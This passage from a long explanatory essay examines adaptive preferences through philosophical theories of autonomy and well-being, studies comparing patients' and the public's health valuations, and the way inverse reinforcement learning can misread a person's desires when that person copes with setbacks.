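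The fox passes up the grapes because he thinks they are sour. He could not keep thinking so if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach. The influence on him is therefore covert, which is why Colburn counts his preference as a threat to autonomy. In character planning, nothing needs to be hidden, because the person has decided to change.

This improves on the unconscious reading because it doesn't count hunger or the need for sleep as defective. But the test is more convincing when adaptation has produced an opinion than when a fox has merely lost his appetite for grapes. If somebody tells this fox that he stopped wanting grapes because he couldn't reach them, he can accept the explanation and still not want any. His adaptation was unconscious but not covert. Colburn holds that adaptive preferences always form covertly, and so would have to say that this fox's preference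 is not adaptive in the relevant sense, even though it formed unconsciously, just as Elster describes. Colburn also accepts that the proposal depends on a conception of autonomy that others may reject.

### Do the person's reasons change too?

Some philosophers judge adapted preferences by what the person ends up preferring, rather than by whether anything was hidden from them. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. As Colburn explains the view, someone with sour grapes changes their preference about one thing without reconsidering things of that kind, while a planner can also change the reasons behind the preference.

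A fox might still love sweet fruit and agree that plump red grapes are sweet, but now rank a bunch of them below a turnip. His ranking no longer follows from his reasons. If he had instead trained himself to enjoy plain food, his reasons would have changed too, and his new ranking would follow from them.

David Zimmerman objects that Bovens's focus on the content of preferences is misplaced and leaves out important kinds of sour grapes. For example, a fox might persuade himself that all red grapes are sour. His reasons would then support his ranking, but only because he had deceived himself more thoroughly. It would be odd if he could cure his irrationality by deceiving himself about more grapes.

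In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, Zimmerman (2003) also doubts that deliberate changes are always safe, arguing that intentionally resigning oneself to oppressive conditions, or *self-abnegation*, can compromise autonomy as much as sour grapes can. In character building, by contrast, people's own values guide the change, though Zimmerman grants that it remains unclear exactly how the two differ. Colburn could answer that people who resign themselves may fail the endorsement condition because they don't judge the lives they are adjusting to as valuable, but this works only if their judgement has not adapted along with their desires.

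### Unavailability as the wrong kind of reason

Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, traces the defect to an error in reasoning. Eftekhari starts from Donald Davidson's account of how people decide what to do, in which they judge each option by particular criteria and then reach an overall judgement that can take other things into account. A dieter may judge a dessert best on every criterion and still turn it down because of a long-term plan.

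*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* uses the example of a choice between two cars. One uses less fuel, the other has a more elegant interior, and the buyer cares more about fuel because they have a long drive to work. We can illustrate this with scores out of 10 and weights that add up to 1.

| | Economical car | Elegant car |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 9 | 5 |
| Interior | 4 | 8 |
| Total, with weights of 0.7 for fuel and 0.3 for interior | 7.5 | 5.9 |
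| Total if the buyer marks the economical car down to 6 for fuel | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Total if the buyer swaps the two weights | 5.5 | 7.1 |

Now the dealer sells the last economical car to somebody else. The buyer can sensibly buy the elegant one, because availability is relevant to the overall judgement. But the economical car uses no more petrol than before, so the buyer has no reason to lower its score. The drive to work is also just as long, so the buyer has no reason to care less about fuel. A buyer who does either will come to think that the elegant car was better all along. Eftekhari calls such preferences *prima facie* irrational, meaning irrational unless something else justifies them.

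The residents in Yongsatianchot and Marsella's hurricane model make the same error when they decide to stay and then care less about flooding. Distancing in EMA is another example, since Maria values winning less only because she is losing. Wishful thinking is not an example, because a person who overrates their chances misjudges what is available, and may not have changed their opinion of how good it is.

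Eftekhari allows people to keep pursuing a hopeless goal if dropping it would betray their deepest values. The account's weakness is that losing an option often changes other things as well. If the buyer had lost the economical car and also moved next door to the office, caring less about fuel would be reasonable. Losses that matter usually bring many such changes, and it can be hard to tell which of them changed the weights.

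### The person's own verdict

A more lenient view presumes that people have some reason to act on their preferences, wherever they came from. Much of what people like depends on what was available to them, such as the food they grew up with or the career they drifted into, and nobody thinks these tastes are irrational. On this view, an adapted preference is worth pursuing if the person would endorse it on reflection, and suspect if they would disown it.

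This leaves the decision with the person concerned, which is an advantage, but it is hard to say what kind of reflection counts. A moment's thought is not enough, because people can reflect on circular preferences and see nothing wrong with them, and the test can't require full information about every alternative, because nobody has it. A person who has adapted thoroughly will also use adapted standards when they reflect, so a fox who now thinks that wanting grapes is childish will be glad to have stopped wanting them.

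### Is adaptation a red herring?

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that it is a mistake to focus on adaptation. Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, and claims only that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Eftekhari reports that Dorsey examines the most prominent explanations of the problem and finds that they rely on some consideration other than adaptation.

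The features that might make an adaptive preference bad can also occur without adaptation. One is that the preference is for something worthless, but the same is true of a person who could have done anything and chose to spend their life sorting bottle tops. Another is covert influence, which affected the cinema audience without removing any of their options. A third is that people would disown the preference on reflection, as they would plenty of ordinary cravings. Adaptation can also be harmless, as it is for the adults who no longer want to be astronauts.

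Eftekhari agrees that only some adaptive preferences are problematic, and rejects the idea that theorists should begin by suspecting a preference because it is adaptive. But Eftekhari maintains that the car buyer's error is about unavailability. Anyone describing it has to mention that the buyer lost an option and treated the loss as evidence about the car. Adaptation is therefore part of the defect in these cases.

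Dorsey's supporters could reply that the error is one instance of a more general mistake, which is letting one consideration change an unrelated judgement. A manager who marks down an applicant's mathematics because the applicant was rude makes the same mistake, even though nothing was unavailable. If they are right, the general mistake explains what is wrong, and adaptation is only one of its causes. The reply to Dorsey therefore explains how some preferences go wrong through adaptation, but it does not show that adaptation is a fault in itself, and Eftekhari never claimed that it was. Dorsey and Eftekhari agree that finding that a preference is adaptive is not enough reason to discount it.

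### The pianist under each test

The pianist whose hand injury ended his concert career could have come to prefer teaching in at least two ways. In the unconscious version, he gradually comes to think that concert life is shallow, that touring is mostly vanity and that audiences don't listen. He toured for years without thinking so, and he has learned nothing new about concert life since. He sincerely believes that he prefers teaching because concert life is shallow, and it doesn't occur to him that his injury has anything to do with it.

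In the deliberate version, he still thinks a concert career is a fine thing, but he knows he can't have one and is tired of grieving for it. He takes on pupils, makes a point of noticing what he enjoys about their progress, and stops reading about other pianists' tours. After some years he wants to teach more than he wants to perform.

| Test | Unconscious version | Deliberate version |
|---|---|---|
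| Causal process | No verdict, since both versions have causes | No verdict |
| Unconscious process | Defective | Not defective |
| Drives or meta-preferences | Defective, unless a wish about his own desires was at work | Not defective |
| Colburn: covert influence | Defective if he couldn't keep his opinion of concerts once he knew its cause | Not defective if he would endorse the life he planned |
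| Bovens: coherence | Defective if his other views about music still favour performing | Not defective if his reasons changed with his ranking |
| Eftekhari: error in reasoning | Defective, because the injury lowered his opinion of concert life | Not defective, because the injury affected only his overall judgement |
| The person's own verdict | Not defective if he would stand by it on reflection | Not defective if he would stand by it on reflection |
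| Dorsey: red herring | Any defect must come from something other than adaptation | Any defect must come from something other than adaptation |

Most of the tests favour the deliberate pianist, but small changes to the story make them disagree. Suppose he can't talk himself out of his grief, so he asks a hypnotist to convince him that concert life is shallow. Colburn allows character planning to use covert means as long as the decision to use them was open, so this could still count as planning. But under Eftekhari's test, he ends up with the same unfounded opinion as the unconscious pianist, for the same bad reason.

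Suppose that the pianist who adapted unconsciously later comes to think that all public performance is vain, for his pupils as much as for himself. His preferences are now coherent, so he passes Bovens's test. He still fails Eftekhari's, because no fact about performance led him to this view, and he may well fail Colburn's.

A third pianist might openly set out to stop wanting anything from music, only to be rid of the pain, and teach without seeing any value in it. He has no false opinion of concerts and is fully aware of the change in himself, so he would pass both Eftekhari's test and Colburn's independence condition. He fails only on endorsement, since he wouldn't judge his new life to be valuable. Zimmerman was concerned with resignation to oppression, but this case suggests that deliberate resignation can also produce a defective preference when the cause is a hand injury.

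The most difficult case may be a pianist who adapts unconsciously and then hears the explanation from a friend. He admits that the injury probably did sour him on concerts, but says that he loves teaching anyway. He stands by his preference, so it is sound on the lenient view. Colburn could accept it too from that point on, because the pianist now has a reason that doesn't need to be hidden. Eftekhari's test would still count against his low opinion of concert life, but he no longer needs that opinion to justify teaching. A preference can thus go from defective to sound while the preference itself and the behaviour it leads to stay the same.

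### What an observer would have to know

All these pianists teach and turn down concerts, so a record of those choices can't distinguish them. The further facts an observer needs depend on the test. Eftekhari's test requires knowing what the pianist thinks of concert life, whether his opinion has changed, and whether the injury or something he learned changed it. The lenient view requires knowing what he would say after reflecting, which he may never have done. On Dorsey's position, the history of the preference matters less, but judging whether teaching is good for the pianist then requires a theory of what makes a life go well, which observation can't supply.

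Behaviour is most useful as evidence when applying Bovens's test. If the pianist calls concert life empty but plays recordings of his own recitals every night and pushes his best pupils towards the stage, his preferences don't seem to fit together. Even this is only suggestive, because he may think performing is right for his pupils but wrong for him.

An observer could ask him about his values. Costella discusses Binder's proposal to work out which preferences are reasonable for a person from how their deeper values or identities rank the options. But Costella points out that people may not have access to all these values or know how each would rank the options, and that others have difficulty eliciting them in practice.

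A further problem with Colburn's test is that the obvious way to apply it may change the result. Somebody has to tell the pianist where his opinion of concerts came from to find out whether he could keep it once he knew. If he then abandons it, the influence may have been covert, or he may just be embarrassed to resemble the fox. If he keeps it, he may have good reasons, or he may not believe the explanation.

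## How far should the contentment of people in bad circumstances be trusted?

The pianist lost his career, but he still had an education, an income and other work he could do. Economists and philosophers who study poverty worry about people who have adjusted to having far less. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in Begon's *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, describes the beggar without hope, the dominated housewife and the hardened unemployed, who take pleasure in small mercies and "suppress intense suffering for the necessity of continued survival". If a researcher asks such people how satisfied they are, they may sincerely give a cheerful answer.

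### Small mercies

Sen concludes that measures of satisfaction understate deprivation. Suppose two villages have no clinic. The first lost its clinic last year, and its people rate their lives at 4 out of 10. The second has never had one, and its people rate theirs at 7. A planner who relies on these ratings will build in the first village, although people in the second may have more untreated illness. Judged by such ratings, people will seem to have a weaker claim to something the longer they have gone without it.

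Elster's landowner made a similar mistake by consulting the fox after building the fence. But Begon notes that Sen's examples don't fit Elster's account of what happens in the mind. The fox fools himself, whereas many people in Sen's examples know they are suffering and work hard not to dwell on it. This effort is closer to character planning, which Elster thought harmless.

Sen's alternative is the *capability approach*, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be, such as being well fed or educated. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum uses adaptive preferences to argue for a list of central capabilities that everyone should have. She gives the example of a woman who sees no reason to protest when she earns less than a man for harder work. Nussbaum thinks that explaining what is wrong here requires a standard that doesn't depend on what the woman wants. In Begon's summary,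 Nussbaum counts a preference as adaptive if a person formed it when their options were limited and it is for something they ought not to prefer, regardless of how carefully they thought about it. By this test, we can trust a woman's unreflective wish for economic independence but not her carefully considered acceptance of beatings.

People may still decline what is on the list of capabilities. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to eat. However, anyone who sincerely rejects an item risks being told that they have merely adapted. Sen's argument rules out only theories on which a good life consists entirely in getting what one already wants, so it doesn't establish that there should be a list.

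### Khader's objection

Serene Khader, in a chapter of Drydyk and Keleher's *Routledge Handbook of Development Ethics* (2019), argues that it is often inaccurate and disrespectful to say that deprived people's preferences are not autonomous, although this may seem more respectful than telling them what a good life is. Many people have thought hard about the customs that hold them back and have planned around them. A theorist who assumes that they haven't reflected has an excuse to ignore what they say.

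Khader reserves the term "adaptive preferences" for the worrying ones, which she defines by their relation to well-being. A preference counts if it is incompatible with basic flourishing, if the person formed it when basic flourishing was unavailable, and if they would reverse it under better conditions. A deprived woman's preference for pineapple over mango fails the first condition, and a prosperous climber's love of dangerous mountains fails the second. Applying the third means predicting what the person would prefer in circumstances they may never have experienced.

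Khader wants the standard of flourishing to be minimal, vague and reached through deliberation across cultures. A critic can then object to a preference without dictating what should replace it. Some campaigners against female genital cutting, for instance, have created new coming-of-age rituals to take its place.

### A bargain that looks like acceptance

People who seem to accept their situation sometimes have not adapted to it. Sen thought that many South Asian women had come to believe they deserved less food than men. The economist Bina Agarwal replied in 1997 that such women were getting food covertly. Khader's chapter recounts that they held secret picnics, and that some pretended to be possessed by spirits so they could eat forbidden foods. They deferred to their husbands in public because their long-term security, including their food, depended on their husbands' favour.

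An observer who saw only the family meals would have concluded that these women didn't want a larger share. A development worker who believed this might have tried to raise their self-esteem, which would have done little good if they already objected to the arrangement and had no other means of support.

Khader counts forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences, but *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that they shouldn't be. It gives the example of a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on marriage to a financially stable man. The mother's values may be sound, but she lacks food. The dispute is partly about how to define "adaptive preference", but it also affects the choice of remedy. Someone who has made a forced trade-off can be expected to take a better option when it appears, while someone who has stopped valuing that option may turn it down.

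Any theory that questions people's preferences risks *paternalism*, treating people as though they were not the best judges of their own interests. The risk is greater when theorists in rich countries write about women in poor ones. The philosopher Uma Narayan criticised Western feminists for seeing these women as "dupes of patriarchy". Khader recommends starting from the assumption that people don't usually want what is bad for them, and asking what constraints they face. The people concerned should help decide whether anything is wrong with their preferences and what to do about it. Involving them is also practical, since outsiders are unlikely to know the details of their lives that explain their choices.

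### Right about one's life, wrong about policy

Begon thinks people in these disputes confuse two ways a preference can mislead. *Well-being adaptive preferences*, which Begon identifies by Colburn's test of covert influence, are a poor guide to a person's interests. *Justice adaptive preferences* are a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A preference can mislead in one or both ways.

| Begon's cases | Misleads about the person's interests? | Misleads about just policy? |
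|---|---|---|
| A deaf person prefers a life without music, because of influences they would not endorse | Yes | No, if they have other aesthetic experiences |
| A deaf person doesn't want to take part in politics, because of influences they would not endorse | Yes | Yes |
| A disabled person avoids universities that exclude people like them, but would like an accessible one | No | The choice does, but the underlying preference does not |
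| A disabled person meets prejudice from employers and deliberately puts friends and hobbies before work | No | Yes |
| A woman gives up science because of a sexist teacher, and now agrees that science is not for women | No, given her current preferences | Yes |

Many theories of justice use preferences to help determine what everyone is entitled to, and to determine whether a person who goes without something has chosen to. Begon argues that the preference for friends and hobbies over work shouldn't be used for either purpose in this case, because it doesn't show that meaningful work is unimportant or that the person gave it up voluntarily. But the preference may be a sensible response to prejudice, so a government can tackle the prejudice without treating the person as irrational.

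The distinction answers much of the worry about disrespect, but it relies on a theory of justice to determine which opportunities people are owed, and Begon doesn't defend one here. The last case is also disputable. Begon accepts that someone who has thoroughly absorbed a low opinion of herself may still judge her own interests reliably, but on Khader's definition, her preference would be bad for her if it kept her from basic flourishing and she would reverse it in better conditions.

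### Good at forty-five, bad at fifteen

A person's age may matter too. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. The argument depends on *transformative experiences*, which change people so deeply that different things become good for them.

Imagine a girl who has to leave school at fifteen to marry. At forty-five, her life centres on her household and she has no wish for a career. Given who she has become, running the household may now be better for her than starting a career. But finishing school would have changed her too, perhaps into someone with an even better life. From the fifteen-year-old's point of view, finishing school was the better path. Terlazzo maintains that both judgements can be correct on all the most widely defended theories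 of well-being.

If so, it makes sense to respect the woman's preference while keeping the next fifteen-year-old in school. Comparing the two lives is difficult because each might suit the person who ended up living it.

Terlazzo's conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants to discount adapted preferences altogether. Some philosophers reject such discounting for another reason. *Subjectivists* about well-being hold that something is good for a person to the extent that the person favours it under certain conditions. Most of them require those conditions to be ideal, partly so that attitudes formed under oppression don't count. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that this requirement is a mistake, and that subjectivists can count people's actual attitudes and still explain why their well-being involves more than satisfying the adapted ones.

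One way to assess a person's contentment is to consider everything else she cares about. A woman who thinks a disobedient wife deserves a beating may still hate pain and want her children to feel safe. If she left her husband, she might come to value freedoms she had never known, and these would then count as well. This approach doesn't require anyone to overrule her. It helps less if all her attitudes, including any she would later form, favour the life she has.

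### The disability paradox

Disability is a hard test for these theories. Disabled people report about as much well-being as non-disabled people, and sometimes more, though many non-disabled people regard disability as one of the worst misfortunes. Researchers call this mismatch the *disability paradox*.

Anyone who explains disabled people's contentment by saying that they have adapted and can't see what they are missing is assuming that they are missing something, which is the point in dispute. Khader's definition doesn't settle this either, because to apply it we must already know whether a disability is incompatible with flourishing. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, concludes that neither autonomy-based nor well-being accounts justify a blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgements.

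Non-disabled people's view of disability also has weaknesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), people have often held it without reflection, and have focused on the supposed disadvantages of disability itself instead of those that buildings, institutions and attitudes impose.

### What patients and the public say

Health economists have measured a similar disagreement. They give each state of health a value, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. In the *time trade-off* method, they ask how much life a person would give up to avoid a condition. Someone who thinks ten years with the condition are as good as eight in full health gives it a value of 8/10, or 0.8. Multiplying the value by the number of years gives *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which health services use to compare treatments.

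Riis, Loewenstein and Baron describe a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their own quality of life and healthy people estimated it. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, about 200 patients and 221 members of the public used the time trade-off method to value the same descriptions of Crohn's, a bowel disease, with and without fistulas (abnormal channels from the bowel to the skin).

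| Condition | Patients | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Severe Crohn's disease with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Severe Crohn's disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mild Crohn's disease with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mild Crohn's disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |

In *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*, patients with chronic low back pain gave values 0.069 higher than the public's, more than twice the smallest clinically important difference for such patients. The article cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies that also found higher values among patients.

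Other evidence is less consistent. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values for Dementia* describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical conditions overall, though patients gave lower values when researchers used the time trade-off. Patients gave higher values when they rated their own health. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that most of the reported gap between patients and the public came from measurement methods.

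### People who have lived with and without a colostomy

People who have recovered from a condition have lived both with and without it, but they can still judge it differently from people who have it now. After a *colostomy*, which surgeons can sometimes reverse, the bowel empties through an opening in the abdomen into a bag. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had had theirs reversed, and 567 members of the public. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as people who had never had one. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* reports a gap of 0.20 between former and current patients, equivalent to two years of full health per decade.

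Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients misremembered their experience and relied instead on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them. But current patients may have been coping by playing down the drawbacks, which former patients no longer needed to do. The change of mind would then look like a sign of adaptation under Khader's third condition. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, because it compared different people at one time.

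In a later study, the people with better prospects ended up less content. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, followed 71 people for six months after a colostomy or a similar operation on the small intestine. Thirty had permanent openings, and 41 had openings that surgeons might be able to reverse. On a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), the permanent group's average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89. The reversible group's average went from 5.80 to 5.29, a change too small to distinguish from none.

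The former patients in the 2006 survey must have had reversible colostomies. If they never adapted to them, their low valuations may be an accurate memory of a bad time, and the current patients' higher valuations may be accurate too.

*Happily Hopeless* is also the best evidence here that coping contributes to contentment. The two groups had much the same disability for the same length of time and reported similar trouble with symptoms, so practical experience is unlikely to explain the difference. EMA would also predict the difference. But only 33 people gave usable ratings at both the start and the end, and patients were not randomly assigned to the groups. People expecting a reversal may also have been less content because they kept comparing their lives with the one they hoped to get back.

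### Coping, learning and changed scales

When patients rate a condition higher than the public does, coping is only one possible reason. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the arguments in 82 articles about whose valuations are more accurate. Some of the explanations it found imply that patients are right.

Healthy people may be bad at predicting what life with an illness would be like. When they imagine becoming ill, they tend to think about the shock of the change and its worst effects, and forget the parts of life that would stay the same. Patients also learn things that no short description of their condition includes. They develop skills and find new ways to do what they care about, like the cyclist who becomes paraplegic and takes up wheelchair exercise. A healthy person who overlooks this will underestimate how good the patient's life is, even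 if the patient has done nothing to feel better about it.

In other cases, the meaning of a rating changes. A man might rate his health at 7 when 10 means running a marathon, and again at 7 after a stroke, when 10 means walking to the shops. The identical ratings would hide a large loss. *It must be awful for them* (2006) suggests that people's own health affects how they distinguish between conditions, and that patients should see a bigger difference between mild and severe ones. If so, it would be too simple to say that patients overvalue a condition or that others undervalue it. In the Crohn's study, however, the gap between mild and severe disease without fistulas was smaller for patients (0.14) than for the public (0.23).

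The remaining explanations are that patients cope by denying how badly their bodies work, lowering their expectations, or ceasing to want what they can no longer do. Denial makes their judgement less accurate. It is less clear whether lower expectations do, since a person who expects less may really be happier, and giving up hopeless goals is weakly linked to well-being.

Helgesson and colleagues tentatively conclude that people who have experienced a condition judge it more accurately than those who haven't, mainly because they are better informed. They also reject the suspicion that patients exaggerate how bad their condition is to get treatment, because patients usually rate their health higher than the public does, which makes a cure look less valuable.

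### Who should decide what treatment is worth?

Health authorities in most countries ask the public to value health conditions, as Kahneman (2008) observed of the UK and elsewhere, but Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency prefers the values of people who have the condition. The choice can change which treatments a health service pays for, for example when patients value a condition at 0.8 and the public values it at 0.6.

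| Treatment | QALYs using patients' values | QALYs using the public's values |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition for ten years | 2 | 4 |
| Keeps someone alive for ten years with the condition | 8 | 6 |

If a health service judges a cure by patients' own ratings of life with the illness, the cure looks less worthwhile when patients have worked hard to live well with it. On Begon's distinction, patients may be right that their lives are good, but it doesn't follow that they have a weaker claim to treatment. Helgesson and colleagues similarly separate the question of how good a state of health is from the question of who should decide how to spend public money. They add that illness may remove opportunities that a patient no longer misses, which is still a loss on some views.

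### Telling harm from better knowledge

The same contentment can therefore be evidence of harm or of better knowledge. An overall rating of someone's life doesn't show which, but more specific evidence can help. If patients are in denial, they should misjudge things that others can check, such as how far they can walk. If their scale has changed, the gap should shrink when researchers ask about particular abilities instead of asking for a number out of ten. If healthy people forecast badly, those who later become ill should be happier than they predicted, without misjudging their condition.

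How far to trust the contentment of people living in poverty or under someone else's control depends partly on whether they can speak safely and whether they know of any alternative. A woman who praises her marriage while her husband is listening tells us little about how she feels. Some disabled people refuse a cure they are offered, so they can't be making the best of something they believe is unavoidable. They may still have adapted earlier, but their contentment no longer depends on having no choice.

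Sometimes we have all of this evidence and find that the person has come to want different things. More data won't settle whether that is a loss. The answer depends on whether well-being consists only in getting what one now wants or also includes opportunities one has stopped caring about. If Terlazzo is right, it also depends on the point in the person's life from which we judge.

A government often doesn't need to settle this before acting. It can make a university accessible without forcing anyone to attend, and Begon recommends working out such options with the people they are meant for. That is far less paternalistic than overriding their choices, but if the patients in *Happily Hopeless* are typical, people who are told their situation may improve could find it harder to be content while they wait.

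## What does a learner get wrong when the person it watches is coping?

Researchers who doubt a patient's contentment can ask her more specific questions, such as how far she can walk. An AI system that learns only by watching people has a record of their choices and a formula that links choices to desires. If coping changes something the formula leaves out, the system has to attribute the resulting change in choices to something else, and often it can adjust only its estimate of what the person desires.

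### Noisily rational choice

The common version of IRL described earlier assumes that people are *noisily rational*, so that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Written out in full, the formula is

P(a) = exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ exp(β × EU(b))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, EU is the expected utility of an action, and the sum runs over all available actions. β measures the person's reliability. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, and if it is very large, the person almost never errs.

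Maria, the player from the description of EMA, values winning at 20 and has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so playing is worth 6 to her. Suppose she can instead leave the game and take something worth 5. With β at 1 she plays 73 per cent of the time, and with β at 5 she plays more than 99 per cent of the time.

Coping can affect this formula in only a few places:

| Strategy | What changes in the formula | What a learner that ignores coping tends to infer |
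|---|---|---|
| Distancing | The utility of the threatened outcome falls | She never wanted it much |
| Silver lining | The utility of a side effect rises | She wanted the side effect all along |
| Wishful thinking | The believed probability of a good outcome rises, or that of a bad one falls | She wants the good outcome more, or minds the bad one less, than she does |
| Suppressing information | The believed probabilities stop responding to news | She doesn't care about the news |
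| Resignation | Nothing, because the formula has no term for intentions | She doesn't want the goal much |
| Procrastination | Nothing, unless the formula includes timing | She doesn't want the goal much |
| Shifting responsibility | Nothing, unless blame affects a utility | Nothing false about this choice |

A learner that ignores coping does best when the person copes by distancing, because the lower utility it infers is the person's actual current utility. It is wrong only about their past utility, and perhaps their future utility. When the person copes by resignation, it is wrong about their current utility too.

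### Maria leaves the game

These figures are only illustrative. Before Maria copes, she plays, because playing is worth 6 to her and leaving is worth 5. If distancing cuts the utility of winning from 20 to 15, playing is worth 4.5 and she leaves. If she is resigned, she also leaves, although she still values winning at 20.

Suppose a learner is given the odds and the value of the alternative, and assumes for simplicity that Maria always takes the better option. In both cases, it sees her leave and infers that u, the utility of winning, is below 16.7, because 0.3 × u must be less than 5.

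Later the learner has to choose on her behalf. The chance of winning is now 90 per cent, and the sure alternative is worth 15.

| Maria | Utility of winning | Value of playing at 30% (alternative: 5) | What she does | Value of playing at 90% (alternative: 15) | What the learner does for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distanced | 15 | 4.5 | Leaves | 13.5 | Declines, which suits her |
| Resigned | 20 | 6 | Leaves | 18 | Declines, which costs her 3 |

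Any utility below 16.7 makes the second game worth less than 15, so the learner declines whichever Maria it is serving. The distanced Maria would also decline today, though she would have played before she coped. Because the learner keeps her out of the game, it never observes her playing at good odds, which might have corrected it.

Allowing for noise doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learner sets β at 1 and initially gives equal odds to 20 and 15 as Maria's utility from winning. If she values winning at 20, the formula gives her a 27 per cent chance of leaving, and if she values it at 15, a 62 per cent chance. One departure is weak evidence, but after the resigned Maria has turned down ten such games, the learner's odds will favour 15 over 20 by more than 4,000 to 1.

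Estimating β from the same data wouldn't help. If winning is worth 20, playing is the better option, and no amount of noise can make her choose the worse option more than half the time. The formula can account for someone who always leaves only by lowering the utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues showing that this is a general weakness of assuming noisy rationality. People's departures from rationality are often systematic, and repeated errors in one direction distort the inference.

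Wishful thinking produces the opposite error. Suppose Maria still values winning at 20 but believes her chance of winning is 40 per cent, when it is really 30. She turns down a sure 7 because she thinks playing is worth 8. A learner that uses the true chance infers that 0.3 × u is more than 7, so u, the value she places on winning, is above 23.3. It will then enter her in games that are bad for her by her own standards. At an even chance of winning, for example, it will pass up a sure 11 for a game that is worth 10 to her.

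She might also cope in both ways, so that winning is worth 15 to her and she thinks her chance is 40 per cent. Playing then seems to be worth 6, as it did before she coped, so she makes the same choice between the game and a sure 5. A learner watching that choice could not tell that anything had changed.

### How one mistake spreads

A learner needs to predict what people want in situations it has never observed. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that it can do so by reasoning from one value to another. Few people have ever had to show that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but anyone who knows that they value their health can infer it. On this account, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus its effect on the chances of other things the person cares about. If a woman gets a flu vaccination, a learner can infer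 that she wants to avoid flu, and then predict what else she would do to avoid it.

The same reasoning can spread an error. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to her, and the vaccine would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 10. The vaccination is then worth 10, so she should accept a trip to the clinic whose inconvenience she rates at 5. But flu worries her, and she has persuaded herself that her risk is only 4 per cent and that the vaccine would halve it. The vaccination then seems worth only 2, so she stays at home. A learner using the true risks infers that avoiding flu is worth less than 50 to her. It will then undervalue everything else that protects her from flu, including measures she has no comforting beliefs about.

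### Many desires fit the same behaviour

Behaviour is an incomplete guide to desire even when nobody is coping. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published some of the first IRL algorithms in 2000, recognised that inferring reward from behaviour has degenerate solutions. If a person's reward is zero whatever happens, every way of behaving is optimal, so a reward of zero fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

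Amin and Singh later separated two sources of ambiguity. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change a person's choices. The second disappears if the learner can watch the person in enough different settings. If Maria always takes the better option, a learner can keep raising the sure alternative until she switches. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, she switches at 6, so winning has a utility of 20.

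This method depends on her choosing well. Armstrong and Mindermann identify a third kind of ambiguity, which arises when the learner doesn't know how rational the person is. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, habit and bias. Together these produce a *policy*, which is what the person would do in every situation. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows the whole policy and only has to work out which planner and reward produced it.

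They prove that any reward function at all could have done so. The proof is very short. For any policy, one can define a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is, and this planner is compatible with every reward function. Maria's departure from the first game, for instance, has all of these explanations:

| Planner | Utility of winning | Why she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 15 | Playing is worth 4.5 and leaving is worth 5 |
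| Drops a goal when the odds are poor | 20 | She has stopped trying to win |
| Leaves whatever she wants | Any number | Her desires make no difference |
| Takes the worst option | −15, with −5 for the sure alternative | Leaving (−5) is worse than playing (−4.5) |

An AI system that picks the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it as *regret*, the gap between what the system achieves for the person and the best it could have achieved. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they show that a system that knows nothing about the planner can't rule out a regret at least half as large as the worst possible, whatever it does.

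### Why simple explanations don't help

When scientists have too many explanations, they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't help here, even though the last two rows of the table look contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. Degenerate explanations are among the shortest possible because they need only the policy and a few extra lines. In one, the person's planner always yields this policy and their reward is zero. In another, the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do.

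A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people would have to include the size of that difference.

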